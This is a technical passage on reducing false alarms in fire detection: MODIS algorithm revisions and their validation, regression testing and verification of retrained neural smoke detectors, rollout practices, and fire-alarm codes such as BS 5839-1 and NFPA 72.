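A clearing with no fire can pass the first four steps. The sun heats the open ground, which also reflects sunlight at 4 micrometres, while the forest around it stays cool. Readings across the forest vary little, so even a modest difference stands out. In an earlier study that Giglio and colleagues cite, Schroeder and others put the false-alarm rate associated with small clearings in the Brazilian Amazon at about 35%.

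Collection 6 adds a rejection test for clearings. It rejects a daytime fire pixel if all three of these conditions hold:

- T11 exceeds the surrounding average by more than 3.7 times the spread, because a clearing is warm throughout.
- Near-infrared reflectance is above 0.28, which is typical of large areas of tropical forest.
- T4 is below 325 K, so the fire signal is weak.

The hypothetical readings below show how the test separates a clearing from a small fire with the same T4. The spread in the surrounding forest is about 1 K.

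| | Surrounding forest | Clearing without fire | Small fire in the forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T4 | 300 K | 316 K | 316 K |
| T11 | 297 K | 305 K | 297.4 K |
| T4 − T11 | 3 K | 11 K | 18.6 K |
| Collection 5 | No fire | Fire | Fire |
| Collection 6 | No fire | No fire | Fire |

The test is more likely to miss a small fire inside a clearing. The pixel is already warm at 11 micrometres, so the algorithm rejects it until T4 reaches 325 K. In this example, that would take about 225 square metres of flame. Collection 5 would have reported a smaller fire there, if only because it reported the clearing even when nothing was burning. This matters in the Amazon, where people burn felled trees to clear land.

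### Finding large fires under smoke

Fixing the second fault required looser rules. Thick smoke is bright, so Collection 5 sometimes classified smoky pixels as cloud or excluded them for reflecting too much light. Collection 6 raises the reflectance limit and adjusts the cloud test.

Collection 6 also replaces the fixed starting thresholds, which were 310 K for daytime T4 and 10 K for T4 − T11. Several studies had found 310 K too high to detect the small, cool fires of some regions. Each new threshold is set, within limits, 5 K above the average for a strip of land about 306 by 30 kilometres. The average leaves out pixels hot enough to be intense fires. Unlike Fuego's locally raised thresholds, the new ones can also go down.

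In one Siberian scene with large fires under smoke, these changes added 95 fire pixels, an increase of nearly 44%. In a South American scene, the T4 threshold fell for 77% of the land pixels, but the T4 − T11 threshold rose almost everywhere. The number of candidates dropped from 49,620 to 4,057.

Looking for weaker fires also makes false alarms from sunlight reflecting off water more likely, so Giglio and colleagues made the sun-glint test slightly stricter at the same time.

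### Checking both versions against 2,466 sharper images

Terra carried a second camera, ASTER, whose pixels were 30 metres wide, so about 1,100 of them fit into one MODIS pixel. Both instruments imaged the ground at the same moment, which matters because a fire can start or go out between two satellite passes.

Giglio and colleagues divided the world into about 640 cells and looked for ASTER images from three periods between 2001 and 2006. For each cell and period, they took up to three images in which MODIS had reported the most fire, plus at least one chosen at random. The random images could show undetected fires, clouds, snow or nothing of interest. This gave them 2,466 images, 140 taken at night. They had used 65 other images from the Brazilian Amazon to set the limits of the clearing test.

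A MODIS fire pixel counted as false if ASTER showed no fire there or in a neighbouring pixel, and every apparent false alarm was inspected by eye. Worldwide, the share of daytime fire pixels that were false fell from 2.4% to 1.2%. None of the 838 night-time fire pixels was false.

Recall was much lower. MODIS missed 86.2% of the pixels in which ASTER found any fire, but ASTER can detect flames covering as little as 4 square metres. MODIS missed fewer than 10% of the pixels that contained at least 140 ASTER fire pixels.

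The regional results show where each correction worked. The figures are approximate changes from Collection 5 to Collection 6, in percentage points.

| Region | Share of detections that were false | Share of real fire pixels detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equatorial Asia | −5 | +1 |
| South America south of the equator | −5 | Little or no change |
| South America north of the equator | −1 | −1 |
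| Central Asia | −1 | +1 |
| Temperate North America | −1 | Little or no change |
| Boreal North America and boreal Asia | Little or no change | +3 |

Several rules changed at once, which usually makes it hard to tell which one helped. But the clearing test mainly affects tropical forest, and the smoke-related rule changes matter most in the far north, so the regional figures largely separate their effects.

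In South America north of the equator, the share of real fire pixels detected and the share of detections that were false both fell by about one point. Because MODIS detects only a small part of the real fire pixels, one point of recall covers many more pixels than one point of precision. In a region with 1,000 real fire pixels, for example, lowering the share detected from 15% to 14% would lose 10 real fire pixels, while lowering the share of false detections from 3% to 2% would remove only about 2 false ones. Giglio and colleagues don't explain the loss of recall in this region. The clearing test is one possible cause, since it can reject small fires in clearings.

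A team that measured only false alarms would have counted this region as a success. It could also have reached a 1.2% false-alarm rate worldwide by discarding every weak detection. Measuring recall on the same images would reveal the fires lost this way. But most fires are tiny, so overall recall would barely change if the algorithm began to miss large ones. Giglio and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of missed fires by fire size and tree cover. Detection improved most clearly for large fires in dense forest, where smoke had hidden them.

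The share of false detections is probably higher in quiet areas than in this sample, because many images came from places where MODIS had reported a lot of fire, and precision depends on the base rate. ASTER covered only a narrow strip in the middle of MODIS's view, so the sample leaves out the edges, where MODIS pixels are larger. Neither instrument reliably detects fires burning under a closed forest canopy, so the comparison with ASTER can't show how many of those MODIS misses. These limitations matter less for comparing the two versions of the algorithm, because both were tested on the same images.

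NASA leaves part of the choice between false alarms and missed fires to users. Each fire pixel has a confidence level of low, nominal or high, and users who want fewer false alarms can ignore the low class. NASA (2026) warns that nobody can set the best cut-off in advance and that users have to find out what works for their purpose.

### Why users need both a version number and a new archive

After changing the algorithm, NASA ran it over the entire archive of raw MODIS data. Without this reprocessing, the record would have been based on one set of rules before 2015 and another afterwards. Partly because of the software change, fires would have seemed to decline in the Amazon and increase in Siberia that year.

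The estimates of a fire's radiated power would have changed even more abruptly, because Collection 6 uses a new formula to calculate them. For fire pixels that both versions detected, the average fell from 56.9 to 47.7 megawatts, or about 16%. A researcher who joined old and new data would have seen a sudden worldwide drop in fire power caused by the new formula.

Version numbers are just as necessary, because two people who download data for August 2005, one before a reprocessing and one after, will get different numbers of fires and otherwise can't tell why. An agency that adjusted its own alarm rules to Collection 5 also needs to know when to retest them. NASA uses the same algorithm for the rapid data, available within three hours of a satellite pass, and the research archive, so a correction reaches fire managers as well as scientists.

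NASA followed a similar procedure for a smaller error in the monthly fire files from VIIRS, the successor to MODIS. The satellite had detected real heat, but a bug had often labelled fixed heat sources as presumed vegetation fires. Changing the detection thresholds would therefore have been the wrong repair. NASA instead corrected the bug in May 2025 and reprocessed all the files as version 3.

### From MODIS to VIIRS

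The corrections lasted about a decade. *NASA Fire Products Update* (Giglio, Hall and colleagues, 2024) listed Collection 6.1 as the current version and called the new 2025 target for Collection 7 "likely optimistic". Terra stopped collecting science data on 1 December 2026, as announced in NASA's *Terra Science Ends on December 1, 2026*. NASA will reprocess the archive one last time as MODIS shuts down, according to its *Transition from MODIS to VIIRS* (2025).

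Terra's error rates may have shifted in its last years even without a change to the algorithm. The satellite crossed the equator at about 10:30 a.m. for most of its life, but its orbit was drifting, and NSIDC's *MODIS* guide gave an expected crossing time of 9:00 by around December 2025. Clearings are cooler at that hour, and fewer fires are burning. The validation images date from 2001 to 2006, so they can't show the effect.

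VIIRS, which flies on three satellites, continues the afternoon observations. One of them, Suomi NPP, was due to stop delivering data in early November 2026, and NASA's *Suomi NPP Observations to Cease on November 2, 2026* (2026) directs users to the other two, NOAA-20 and NOAA-21. But NASA has no replacement for Terra's morning pass, so a fire that burns out before the afternoon may go unrecorded, and changing the algorithm cannot correct this.

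The MODIS validation doesn't apply to VIIRS either. The VIIRS fire product has 375-metre pixels, so a hot warehouse roof fills about seven times as much of a pixel as it did for MODIS. That may be one reason *TS-SatFire*, which presents a dataset for training wildfire models, lists hot roofs, along with clouds, among the causes of false detections. VIIRS is also harder to test because Suomi NPP carries no sharper camera like ASTER, so the reference images have to come from elsewhere, often at a slightly different time.

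### Factories, gas flares and other fixed heat sources

The 1.2% excludes detections at steel mills and similar sites. Giglio and colleagues didn't count these as errors because the heat is real and users can easily recognise the sites by their repeated detections. For a fire service, though, repeated detections of a furnace are still nuisance alarms.

NASA's online fire map, FIRMS, now has a mask for such places. NASA built it in three steps.

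1. It divided the map into cells 400 metres wide and counted the fire detections in each during 2023.
2. It kept the cells with at least five detections.
3. It compared these with lists of industrial plants, volcanoes and other known heat sources, and kept only the matches.

The third step is essential because a wildfire that burns for several days can also produce five detections in one cell. Five is a rule of thumb, and most fixed sources produce far more detections.

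FIRMS keeps the detections that match the mask but tags them. On the night after the Hughes Fire started in California in January 2025, the satellites also detected heat at a landfill about 9 kilometres away. The tag indicated that this heat was probably not part of the wildfire. But NASA notes that a persistent underground fire at the landfill may have contributed to the heat, along with energy production from waste. If so, FIRMS tagged a real fire as a fixed heat source.

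Deleting the detections would be riskier. *Management and climate contributions to satellite-derived active fire trends* excluded every detection near a listed hot spot before analysing ten years of data. That is reasonable for a study of long-term trends, where a few lost fires hardly matter. In an alarm system, the same rule would hide an explosion at a refinery. It would also hide a grass fire that a gas flare had started just outside the fence, because a 400-metre cell covers 16 hectares, usually much more than the flare itself. The mask also goes out of date. If a plant closed in 2024, a mask based on 2023 data would still cover the site, and a later fire there would look like normal operation.

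An alarm system can keep the detections and compare them with what is normal for the site. If a flare usually radiates 5 megawatts in one pixel, a reading of 80 megawatts, or heat in three neighbouring pixels, should still raise an alarm. A small fire beside the flare might not change the reading enough, so the plant would also need detectors on the ground. As with Fuego's raised thresholds, a trial on past fires, in this case at industrial sites, would show how many the mask hides.

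## Testing that an old error stays corrected: model-update experiments and veriFIRE

The MODIS team changed written rules, so it could trace most of the results to particular changes. Retraining a neural network changes thousands or millions of weights together, and nobody can tell from the weights how else the model's behavior has changed. The updated model may no longer raise a known false alarm but miss a fire that the old version detected. A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. The *negative flip rate* is the share of all test cases that are negative flips.

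### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured negative flips on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories. They compared two networks with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If half of those disagreements are negative flips, replacing one network with the other introduces errors on about 5.2% of the images and corrects errors on as many, leaving average accuracy unchanged.

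This happens because many different sets of weights fit the training images about equally well, and which set training reaches depends partly on chance. The sets tend to disagree about ambiguous images, which for a fire detector include faint plumes.

Another of their experiments is closer to retraining on collected alarms. The old model learned from half the images in each category and the new one from all of them. The error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but 4.0% of the test images were negative flips, which means the update corrected about 8.9%. Training the new model from the old model's weights instead of from scratch didn't prevent negative flips. A detector that only separates fire from no fire would have different rates, but it can also have negative flips.

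Yan and colleagues' remedy, *focal distillation*, trains the new model to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. For each training image, it adds this penalty to the usual one for wrong answers:

(α + β × c) × distance between the two models' outputs

Here c is 1 if the old model classified the image correctly and 0 if it didn't. With their preferred values, α = 1 and β = 5, imitation is weighted six times as heavily on images the old model got right as on images it got wrong. The table shows the results for a smaller network, retrained on the same data.

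| Method | Error rate after update | Negative flip rate | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary retraining | 30.3% | 6.4% | 12 million |
| Imitating the old model equally on all images | 31.1% | 3.9% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 12 million |
| Averaging 16 networks, before and after | 26.0% | 1.7% | 187 million |

Averaging works best but needs about 16 times as much computation for every image. Focal distillation adds no computation when the model runs, but it can also reduce the number of errors the update corrects. In the experiment with more training images, it cut negative flips from 4.0% to about 2.9%, but the share of corrected images also fell, from 8.9% to about 6.5%.

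Because α is 1, the new model still learns to imitate the old one a little, even on the frames that the old one got wrong. A team correcting a known false alarm would probably do better to leave those frames out of the imitation penalty.

### Later attempts to prevent negative flips

Adding a category makes negative flips more likely, because the new category competes with the old ones. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), Ricci, Biondi and colleagues expanded a model from 500 ImageNet categories to all 1,000, and 9.15% of the test images from the original categories became negative flips. A fire-detection team makes a similar change when it gives hard negatives their own class, as the STV-FSANet team did.

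Their method raises the new categories' scores during training only, so the model has to learn to separate the old categories from them by a wider margin. The model also learns to imitate both the old model and a separate reference model trained on all the categories. Negative flips fell to about 6%, with an overall error rate between 32.8% and 34.1%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary retraining. The method requires extra computation to train the reference model.

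*Weight interpolation* blends a model's old weights with its new ones, so a weight that went from 1.0 to 0.6 might end up at 0.8. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) proposes this for updates that add training data. If the update is meant to correct a false alarm, giving the old weights too much influence could bring the false alarm back.

One can also change only a few weights. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried this at Fujitsu on a network that sorts car images into seven classes. Their program looked for weights that affected the misclassified images but not the correctly classified ones, then searched for better values. After trying 66 combinations of settings, ten times each, they could repair some front and rear views without causing new errors on test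 images of the same kind, but they couldn't do this for partly hidden cars. When they required no new errors in either the training or the test images, the program often repaired one image or none.

A team also can't rely on predicting negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of them in language-model updates, such as low confidence or a large change in the output. The best signal varied with the task and the update, so it is safer to run the whole test set than only the cases that look risky.

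### A recurrence test set for a dusty road

Suppose a camera looks west over a gravel road. One evening a truck raises dust, the low sun lights it from behind, and the model gives it a smoke score of 0.81. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the model raises a false alarm. The team labels the frames "no smoke" and retrains the model.

A *recurrence test set* is a stored set of past errors and close variants that every new version must pass before release. For this error, it could look like this:

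| Group | Contents | Correct result | What a failure would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original clip | The frames from that evening | No alarm | The correction failed, or a later update undid it |
| Same camera, other days | Dust in low sun on 60 other evenings | No alarm | The model learned that evening's picture |
| Similar scenes elsewhere | Tractors, quarries and dry fields at other cameras | No alarm | The model learned that road |
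| Altered copies | The clip with changes in brightness, noise or framing | No alarm | The correction is fragile |
| Real smoke, same place and hour | Plumes near the road in low sun | Alarm | The model now ignores smoke there |

Passing the original clip is a minimum requirement, and it proves little once the model has trained on that clip. A network with millions of weights can lower the score for those frames by learning the shape of one cloud, or the truck, without learning anything about dust. The clip is still worth keeping in the set because a failure is informative and a later update may bring the error back. Yan and colleagues found negative flips even among the images used for training.

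Footage of dust from other evenings is a better test, provided the team keeps that footage out of training. The team can find similar scenes by running older detectors over archived footage and collecting the dust that triggers false alarms. *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* describes a dataset that took much of its non-smoke material from other detectors' false alarms.

Ide and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models*, offer two recipes for altered copies. They paste small cloud-like patches into a picture, or add noise to all of it:

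altered image = (1 − a) × original + a × σ × random noise

Here a sets the strength of the noise, and σ is the spread of the picture's pixel values. Noise sometimes cut the precision of one type of network, the transformer, by more than 70%, and both types tested struggled to distinguish the cloud patches from smoke. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) adds a reason to run these copies through the old version too. An updated model can still classify a picture correctly but misclassify a slightly altered copy that the old version got right.

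Real smoke is the hardest group to fill and the most important. Without it, a version that ignored the western half of the picture every evening would pass. Few teams will have a recorded fire beside the right road at the right hour, but they may have a permitted burn or be able to use a smoke machine. They can also paste smoke from another recording into the evening frames, though its edges and lighting may show that it was added.

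The test set also becomes less reliable if engineers keep choosing the version that does best on it, because this gradually fits the model to the test even if they never train on the images. As with Fuego's 250 test images, any frame used for training has to be removed from the test set. Keeping half of the clips unused until just before release would help.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the new version raises no false alarm on any of the 60 other evenings. If the true chance of an error is p per evening, the probability of 60 clean evenings is (1 − p)^60. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 4.9%, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. The error could still occur on as many as one dusty evening in 20. The *rule of three* approximates this limit as 3/n for n independent exposures without an error, so lowering it to one in 100 takes about 300 clean evenings.

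Only evenings on which the error could have happened count as exposures, so sixty evenings of rain, or without traffic, provide no evidence about how the model handles sunlit dust. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule and also recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before reporting none.

The team should run the old version on the same evenings. If the old version made this error on only one dusty evening in 100, it would have a 55% chance of raising no false alarms over 60 dusty evenings. The same result from the retrained version would then be weak evidence that retraining had achieved anything.

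Recall is just as uncertain. If a version finds 86 of 100 independent fires, the Wilson interval for its true recall is about 0.78 to 0.91. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual bell-curve formula is unreliable for small test sets and recommends alternatives such as this interval. A fall in recall from 0.86 to 0.82 would mean four more missed fires in every hundred, but it would be hard to detect with a test this small. A team would need about 1,300 fires for each version, in separate sets, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

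Running both versions on the same fires is much more efficient, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for language models. The fires that are easy or hard for both versions cancel out, so only the disagreements matter. For example:

| | New version finds the fire | New version misses the fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version finds the fire | 81 | 5 |
| Old version misses the fire | 1 | 13 |

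The old version finds 86 fires and the new one finds 82. They disagree on six fires, five of which only the old version finds. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time, so the table doesn't prove that recall fell. But it identifies the five lost fires, so someone can look at them. If all five are thin plumes in evening light, the team has good reason to suspect the new "no smoke" examples, even though the difference isn't statistically significant.

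### Why a hundred frames may be only a dozen fires

These calculations assume that the fires are independent. Frames from the same fire share a hillside, camera and weather, so they are not independent, and a model that misses the plume at 14:05 will probably miss it at 14:06.

A common approximation for the *effective sample size* is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number per fire and r is the correlation between results for frames of the same fire. With 100 frames from 10 fires and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample is about 12. Finding smoke in 86 of those frames would then leave recall anywhere from roughly 0.58 to 0.96.

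Published datasets have the same problem. Ide and Yang point out that an earlier smoke model was trained on many frames from only 12 scenes, so its effective sample may have been as small as 12. The test set in *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* has 3,588 smoke images, but they come from 340 videos. The 196 frames in the paired smoke test of *AI4Fire* come from 17 fires, so the paper calculates its uncertainty ranges by resampling whole fires instead of single frames.

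A team dividing data between training and testing also has to keep each fire whole, as Pyronear's did. Splitting by date isn't always enough, because a fire can burn for weeks and continue past the cutoff. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), a study of wildfire smoke pollution forecasts, therefore keeps all overlapping data from the same fire and monitoring site together.

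In the dusty-road case, 20 frames of one dust cloud count as a single exposure. Even footage from 60 separate evenings at one camera gives little evidence of how the model performs on other roads.

### What veriFIRE proved about an airborne detector

Even a large test set contains a limited number of pictures. *Formal verification* tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range, such as every brightness between two limits. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) applied it to an airborne infrared wildfire detector from the company Elbit Systems. The paper describes the system in one place as "being considered" for aircraft and in another as already deployed, so its status is unclear.

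The detector has two neural networks. A proposal network searches the infrared images for suspicious spots and cuts out a small crop around each. A classifier with about 92,000 weights then compares two 25-by-25-pixel frames of the crop, one from before the suspected fire and one current. The engineers chose the alarm threshold by running the detector on recorded flights over land without fires and allowing a set average rate of false alarms.

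Refaeli and colleagues verified only the classifier. They used 2,011 background crops from real flights and planted a simulated fire in the current frame. They then tried to prove two *consistency properties*:

- Intensity: making the planted fire up to twice as strong never brings the score below its starting value.
- Blur: the score stays above the threshold for every permitted position of the fire within a pixel, every amount of blur expected from the sensor, and every intensity in a set range.

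A toy network shows how such a proof can work. Let s be the fire's intensity, which ranges from 1 to 2, and let the score be a − b, where a is the larger of 0 and 2s − 1, and b is the larger of 0 and 2s − 3. At s = 1 the score is 1, so the task is to prove that the score never falls below 1.

1. Over the whole range, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1. The score is therefore at least 0, which isn't enough.
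2. The program splits the range at 1.5. In the lower half, a is at least 1 and b is 0, so the score is at least 1.
3. In the upper half, a is at least 2 and b is at most 1, so the score is again at least 1. This completes the proof for every intensity from 1 to 2, including values that nobody tested.

Real verification programs compute tighter bounds and make many more splits. If they find an input that breaks the property, they return it as a counterexample.

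| | Intensity | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proved | 1,134 | 548 |
| Refuted by a counterexample | 877 | 212 |
| Undecided after four hours | 0 | 1,251 |
| Average time for a proof | 4 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The program settled every intensity question within five minutes. Blur was much harder, partly because it involves four varying quantities instead of one. Cutting each range in half gives two pieces to check for intensity and 16 for blur. The paper gives the number of blur questions as both 1,698 and 2,011, but the results add up to 2,011. The reported average of 36 minutes per blur question apparently counts undecided questions as taking no time. If each undecided question took the full four hours, the average was about 3.1 hours and the whole run used more than 6,000 hours of graphics-processor time, even though the network is very small.

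The 877 refuted intensity cases aren't necessarily missed fires. A score that drops from 0.98 to 0.97 as the fire gets stronger breaks the property but still raises an alarm. A proof of the intensity property also doesn't guarantee an alarm, because the starting score may be below the threshold. The blur results are more relevant to recall, because each of the 212 counterexamples is a planted fire within the permitted range that the classifier would miss.

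To correct the model, the engineers can look for the background texture or fire pattern that caused each counterexample and add similar examples to the training data. But retraining changes the weights, and the existing proofs apply only to the old weights, so the team has to run the verification again for every new version.

Even a complete set of proofs would cover only the chosen backgrounds, simulated fires and ranges, not fires that the proposal network never passes on, smoke between the fire and the sensor, or new kinds of terrain. The blur proofs also rely on a small neural network that approximates the manufacturer's blur model. Refaeli and colleagues measured its error as smaller than the sensor's noise, but they haven't yet verified it formally.

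Neither property concerns false alarms. For the dusty road, one could try to prove that the stored clip's score stays below the alarm threshold at every brightness from half to double the original. If the verifier could handle a network of that size, the proof would be stronger than tests on a few altered copies. It still wouldn't cover the next truck, because nobody can mathematically describe every dust cloud that might appear in low sun.

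### Silent running, staged release and rollback

Live footage contains scenes that no stored test includes. In *silent running*, the shadow mode that Goncalves recommended for CICLOPE, the new version scores the live images while operators still receive only the old version's alarms. The team then compares the two:

| Old version | New version | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | Alarm | Compare the times, since the new alarm may be later |
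| Alarm | No alarm | Use the operator's verdict: a false alarm removed, or a real fire lost |
| No alarm | Alarm | Have someone check the frames |
| No alarm | No alarm | Compare a sample with emergency calls |

The second row takes almost no work to check, because operators have already judged those alarms. But real fires are rare, and the rule of three applies here too. If the old version detects 30 real fires during the trial and the new one detects them all, the new one could still miss up to about 10% of the fires that the old one finds. The trial should also include dry evenings with traffic on the road, or it won't test the correction.

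A *staged release* then limits the harm from errors the trial missed. The team might start with ten of 200 cameras, including the one above the road, and choose places where a neighbouring camera still running the old version covers much of the same ground. If nothing goes wrong for a few weeks, it adds 50 more, then the rest. The team could instead update only the camera above the road, which avoids negative flips at the other 199 but means maintaining two versions.

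Throughout the release, the old version should keep running silently on cameras that have switched to the new one. Otherwise, a fire that only the old version would have detected will not appear in the alarm log.

The team should decide beforehand what would trigger a *rollback*, which means returning to the old version. A single lost fire is probably too strict a trigger. A new version that loses 5% of fires, as in the table of 100 fires, has a 64% chance of losing at least one of the first 20, even if it gains as many elsewhere. The team would do better to count fires lost and gained, and to roll back at once if the losses share a cause or include a fire near houses.

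The old model must go back into service with its own threshold and image processing. A threshold that suits one model may not suit another, as Sandireddy's two detectors showed, so restoring a model without its own threshold can create a new error. A system like Fuego, which sets thresholds from recent scores, also needs a separate score history for each version, and silent running supplies both histories.

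Teams should practise the rollback before they need it, and operators should know which old errors it will bring back. After a rollback, a truck on the gravel road may set off the alarm again, and someone will have to check such alarms by eye until a better version is ready.

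## Building fire-alarm codes: logging false alarms and retesting after a change

Wildfire-camera teams can choose whether to use silent running and staged release. Building fire-alarm codes, however, set rules on what to record after a false alarm and what to test after a change. These rules were developed around smoke and heat detectors, but they also apply to a camera that runs a neural network once it is part of a building's alarm system.

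### Fire services that no longer attend every alarm

Equipment caused 169,153 of the fire false alarms that crews in England attended in 2025, according to MHCLG's *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending December 2025* (2026). This count includes alarms that people set off by accident. It was 6% lower than a year earlier but 21% higher than ten years earlier. Fire Risk Assessment Network's *Fire statistics* gives 178,003 for the year to June 2026.

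London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms* reports 47,500 calls from automatic alarms in 2025, 34% of all incidents the brigade attended. Fewer than 1% of the calls from non-residential buildings turned out to be fires. Since October 2024 the brigade has not sent crews to automatic alarms in most of these buildings between 7 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. unless someone also reports a fire. The policy exempts homes, schools, hospitals and care homes, among others (London Fire Brigade, 2024), and crews still attend every alarm at night.

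The cost rule from the first section also applies to sending fire engines. If 1% of alarms are real, sending a crew to each makes sense only if holding back from a real fire is more than 99 times as bad as a wasted trip. By day, people in the building can usually check and call, so holding back delays the crew by a few minutes, but at night it could mean losing the building.

London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms policy* tells businesses to arrange their own way of checking on site whether an alarm is false or a confirmed fire.

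Other places charge for false alarms. FireRescue1's *Pa. city approves $500 fee for false fire alarms* (2026) reports that Reading, Pennsylvania, introduced a flat $500 fee after about 300 needless alarms in three months. The city wants owners to maintain their systems better, but owners can also avoid the fee by making their detectors less sensitive, and they are not charged when a detector reports a real fire late.

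### What BS 5839-1 asks a site to record and investigate

BS 5839-1 is the British code of practice for fire alarms in non-domestic buildings, and its current edition dates from 30 April 2025. Its recommendations are not legislation (Green, *BS 5839-1*, 2025). They still bind many alarm companies because the National Security Inspectorate, which approves installers, treats them as requirements unless there is written evidence that the client agreed to depart from them (NSI, *Revision of BS 5839-1*, 2025).

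The code's main record is the log book. SCCI Group's *Fire Safety's Quiet Revolution*, an alarm supplier's summary, lists what it should hold:

- the managers responsible for the system, and the maintenance arrangements
- every alarm signal, including tests and drills, with its date and time and the type and location of the device
- the cause, circumstances and category of each false alarm
- all tests, faults, service visits and repairs
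- every agreed *variation*, meaning a departure from the code's recommendations

According to the Fire Industry Association's *Guide to the changes in BS 5839-1:2025* (2025), the previous edition of BS 5839-1 called for only "major" variations to be recorded in the log book and did not define the term.

Designing Buildings' *The causes of false fire alarms in buildings* sorts causes into fire-like phenomena and environmental influences, accidental damage, inappropriate human action, and equipment faults. A model that mistakes dust for smoke doesn't fit neatly into one category, because dust is an environmental influence but the model is also at fault, even though no part of it is broken. Staff who see the alarm logged as "environmental" may clear the dust, while a technician called out for a "fault" will probably find everything in working order. As at Wanlong, the category is of little use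 without the score, the threshold and the model version beside it.

The user should investigate every false alarm, however few there are. Two rates call for more, and the new edition includes a formula for them:

false-alarm rate = 100 × false alarms in the past 12 months / number of automatic detectors

A rate above 4 calls for a preliminary investigation. A rate above 5 calls for an in-depth one, but only in systems with more than 40 automatic detectors.

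| Automatic detectors | False alarms in 12 months | Rate | Investigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 3 | 7.5 | Preliminary |
| 120 | 5 | 4.2 | Preliminary |
| 120 | 7 | 5.8 | In-depth |
| 400 | 16 | 4.0 | Neither |

The last row shows a weakness of the formula, because all 16 alarms could come from one detector and the other 399 would keep the rate down. Cameras cause the opposite problem because one camera can watch an area that would otherwise need many smoke detectors, so each false alarm raises the rate more. Fuego's 0.66 false alarms per camera per day would be a rate of about 24,000, but those notifications went to volunteers at screens and didn't trigger an evacuation.

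The two rates also do not permit false alarms that reach the fire service. In its guidance to businesses, London Fire Brigade accepts that national guidance may allow some false alarms relative to the number of detectors, but it does not consider any rate acceptable for those passed on to the brigade.

The company that commissions or hands over the system has to explain the categories of false alarm and advise the user to investigate false alarms. The managers named in the log book then have to investigate them. A technician services the system about every six months and works out the false-alarm rate at each visit. Under a new addition to the code, nobody should suppress the fault signal to hide a fault that can't be repaired during a visit.

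### Retesting under NFPA 72

The American code, NFPA 72, is more specific about testing after a change. NFPA Journal (2021), the magazine of the association behind the code, explains the rule with a building that gains three new detectors. Installing them changes the *site-specific software*, the programming that tells the alarm panel where each device is and what it should set off. The contractor then has to do two things:

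1. Test the new detectors and every function they activate, such as sounders, lift recall and the labels on the panel.
2. Test another 10% of the detectors and manual call points that the change did *not* affect, up to a maximum of 50.

Cunningham Security (2026), an alarm contractor, gives the same figures for recent editions. The contractor also has to revise the record of completion, which describes the system as installed.

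The second test is a check on the first because it can reveal effects that nobody expected, especially large ones. Suppose a building has 180 supposedly unaffected devices, so the contractor tests 18. If a programming error has disabled 36 of the 180, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. The chance falls to about 41% if the error has disabled five devices, and to 10% if it has disabled one. In a building with 2,000 unaffected devices, the limit of 50 reduces the sample to 2.5%.

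A separate rule covers the panel's *executive software*, the operating program that is the same in every building. After an update, the contractor tests 10% of the system, including at least one device on each circuit.

An owner must keep test reports until a year after the next test. A committee draft from NFPA (2019) also requires a copy of the site-specific software. The copy makes it possible to undo a change, and a wildfire team keeps its old model ready for the same reason.

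The 2025 edition widened the rules on *impairments*, periods when part of the system doesn't work. Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat* explains that they now include taking a system offline for tests or alterations. If the outage lasts more than eight hours, the contractor must notify both the owner and the local authority. Remote updates need care for the same reason, and TheBigRedGuide advises having a technician on site while someone else installs the patch.

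In the FIA's summary, Britain's new edition has no equivalent of the 10% sample, but it counts a firmware update to the alarm panel as a modification that needs a certificate. Before any remote work, someone must assess whether it could interfere with the panel. Afterwards, the responsible person must make sure the system is fully operational.

### A certificate covers a version

These codes deal with the system in a building. A separate set of standards deals with the products in it, and an approved product has passed its tests with particular hardware and software. For Europe's EN 54 series, this is explicit. Bemba, Brotz and colleagues (2017), in *Retention of Conformity Following Modifications of Software*, write that certification includes "a defined software version status". They worked for alarm manufacturers and for VdS, a German certifier, and they proposed a way to update software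 without starting again:

1. The manufacturer builds an automated test system, with at least one test case for every requirement in the standard. The certifier approves it along with the original product.
2. After a change, the manufacturer runs the complete product through these tests, including the parts it didn't touch.
3. It sends the certifier the results, the source code and a description of the change, with the reason for it and the files, modules and functions affected.
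4. The certifier reviews the documents. If the change affects functions covered by the standard, the certifier decides what else needs testing and certifies the product again. Otherwise a test report is enough.

This works well for their example, an alarm panel, because one test can thoroughly check that the panel sounds the alarm when a detector reports fire. No single test can thoroughly check that the detector recognises smoke, because smoke can look different in every room.

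Product tests therefore use a few standard fires. EN 54 has four for point smoke detectors, including smouldering wood and burning polyurethane foam. A retrained model could pass all four and still miss smoke that the old version would have caught, such as a thin plume behind a lorry. Recent editions of UL 268, the American standard for smoke detectors, test for both missed fires and false alarms. A detector has to respond to burning and smouldering foam, but it must not react too early to smoke from broiling hamburgers. Video detectors have their own standards, including ISO 7240-29 and FM Approvals' Class 3232.

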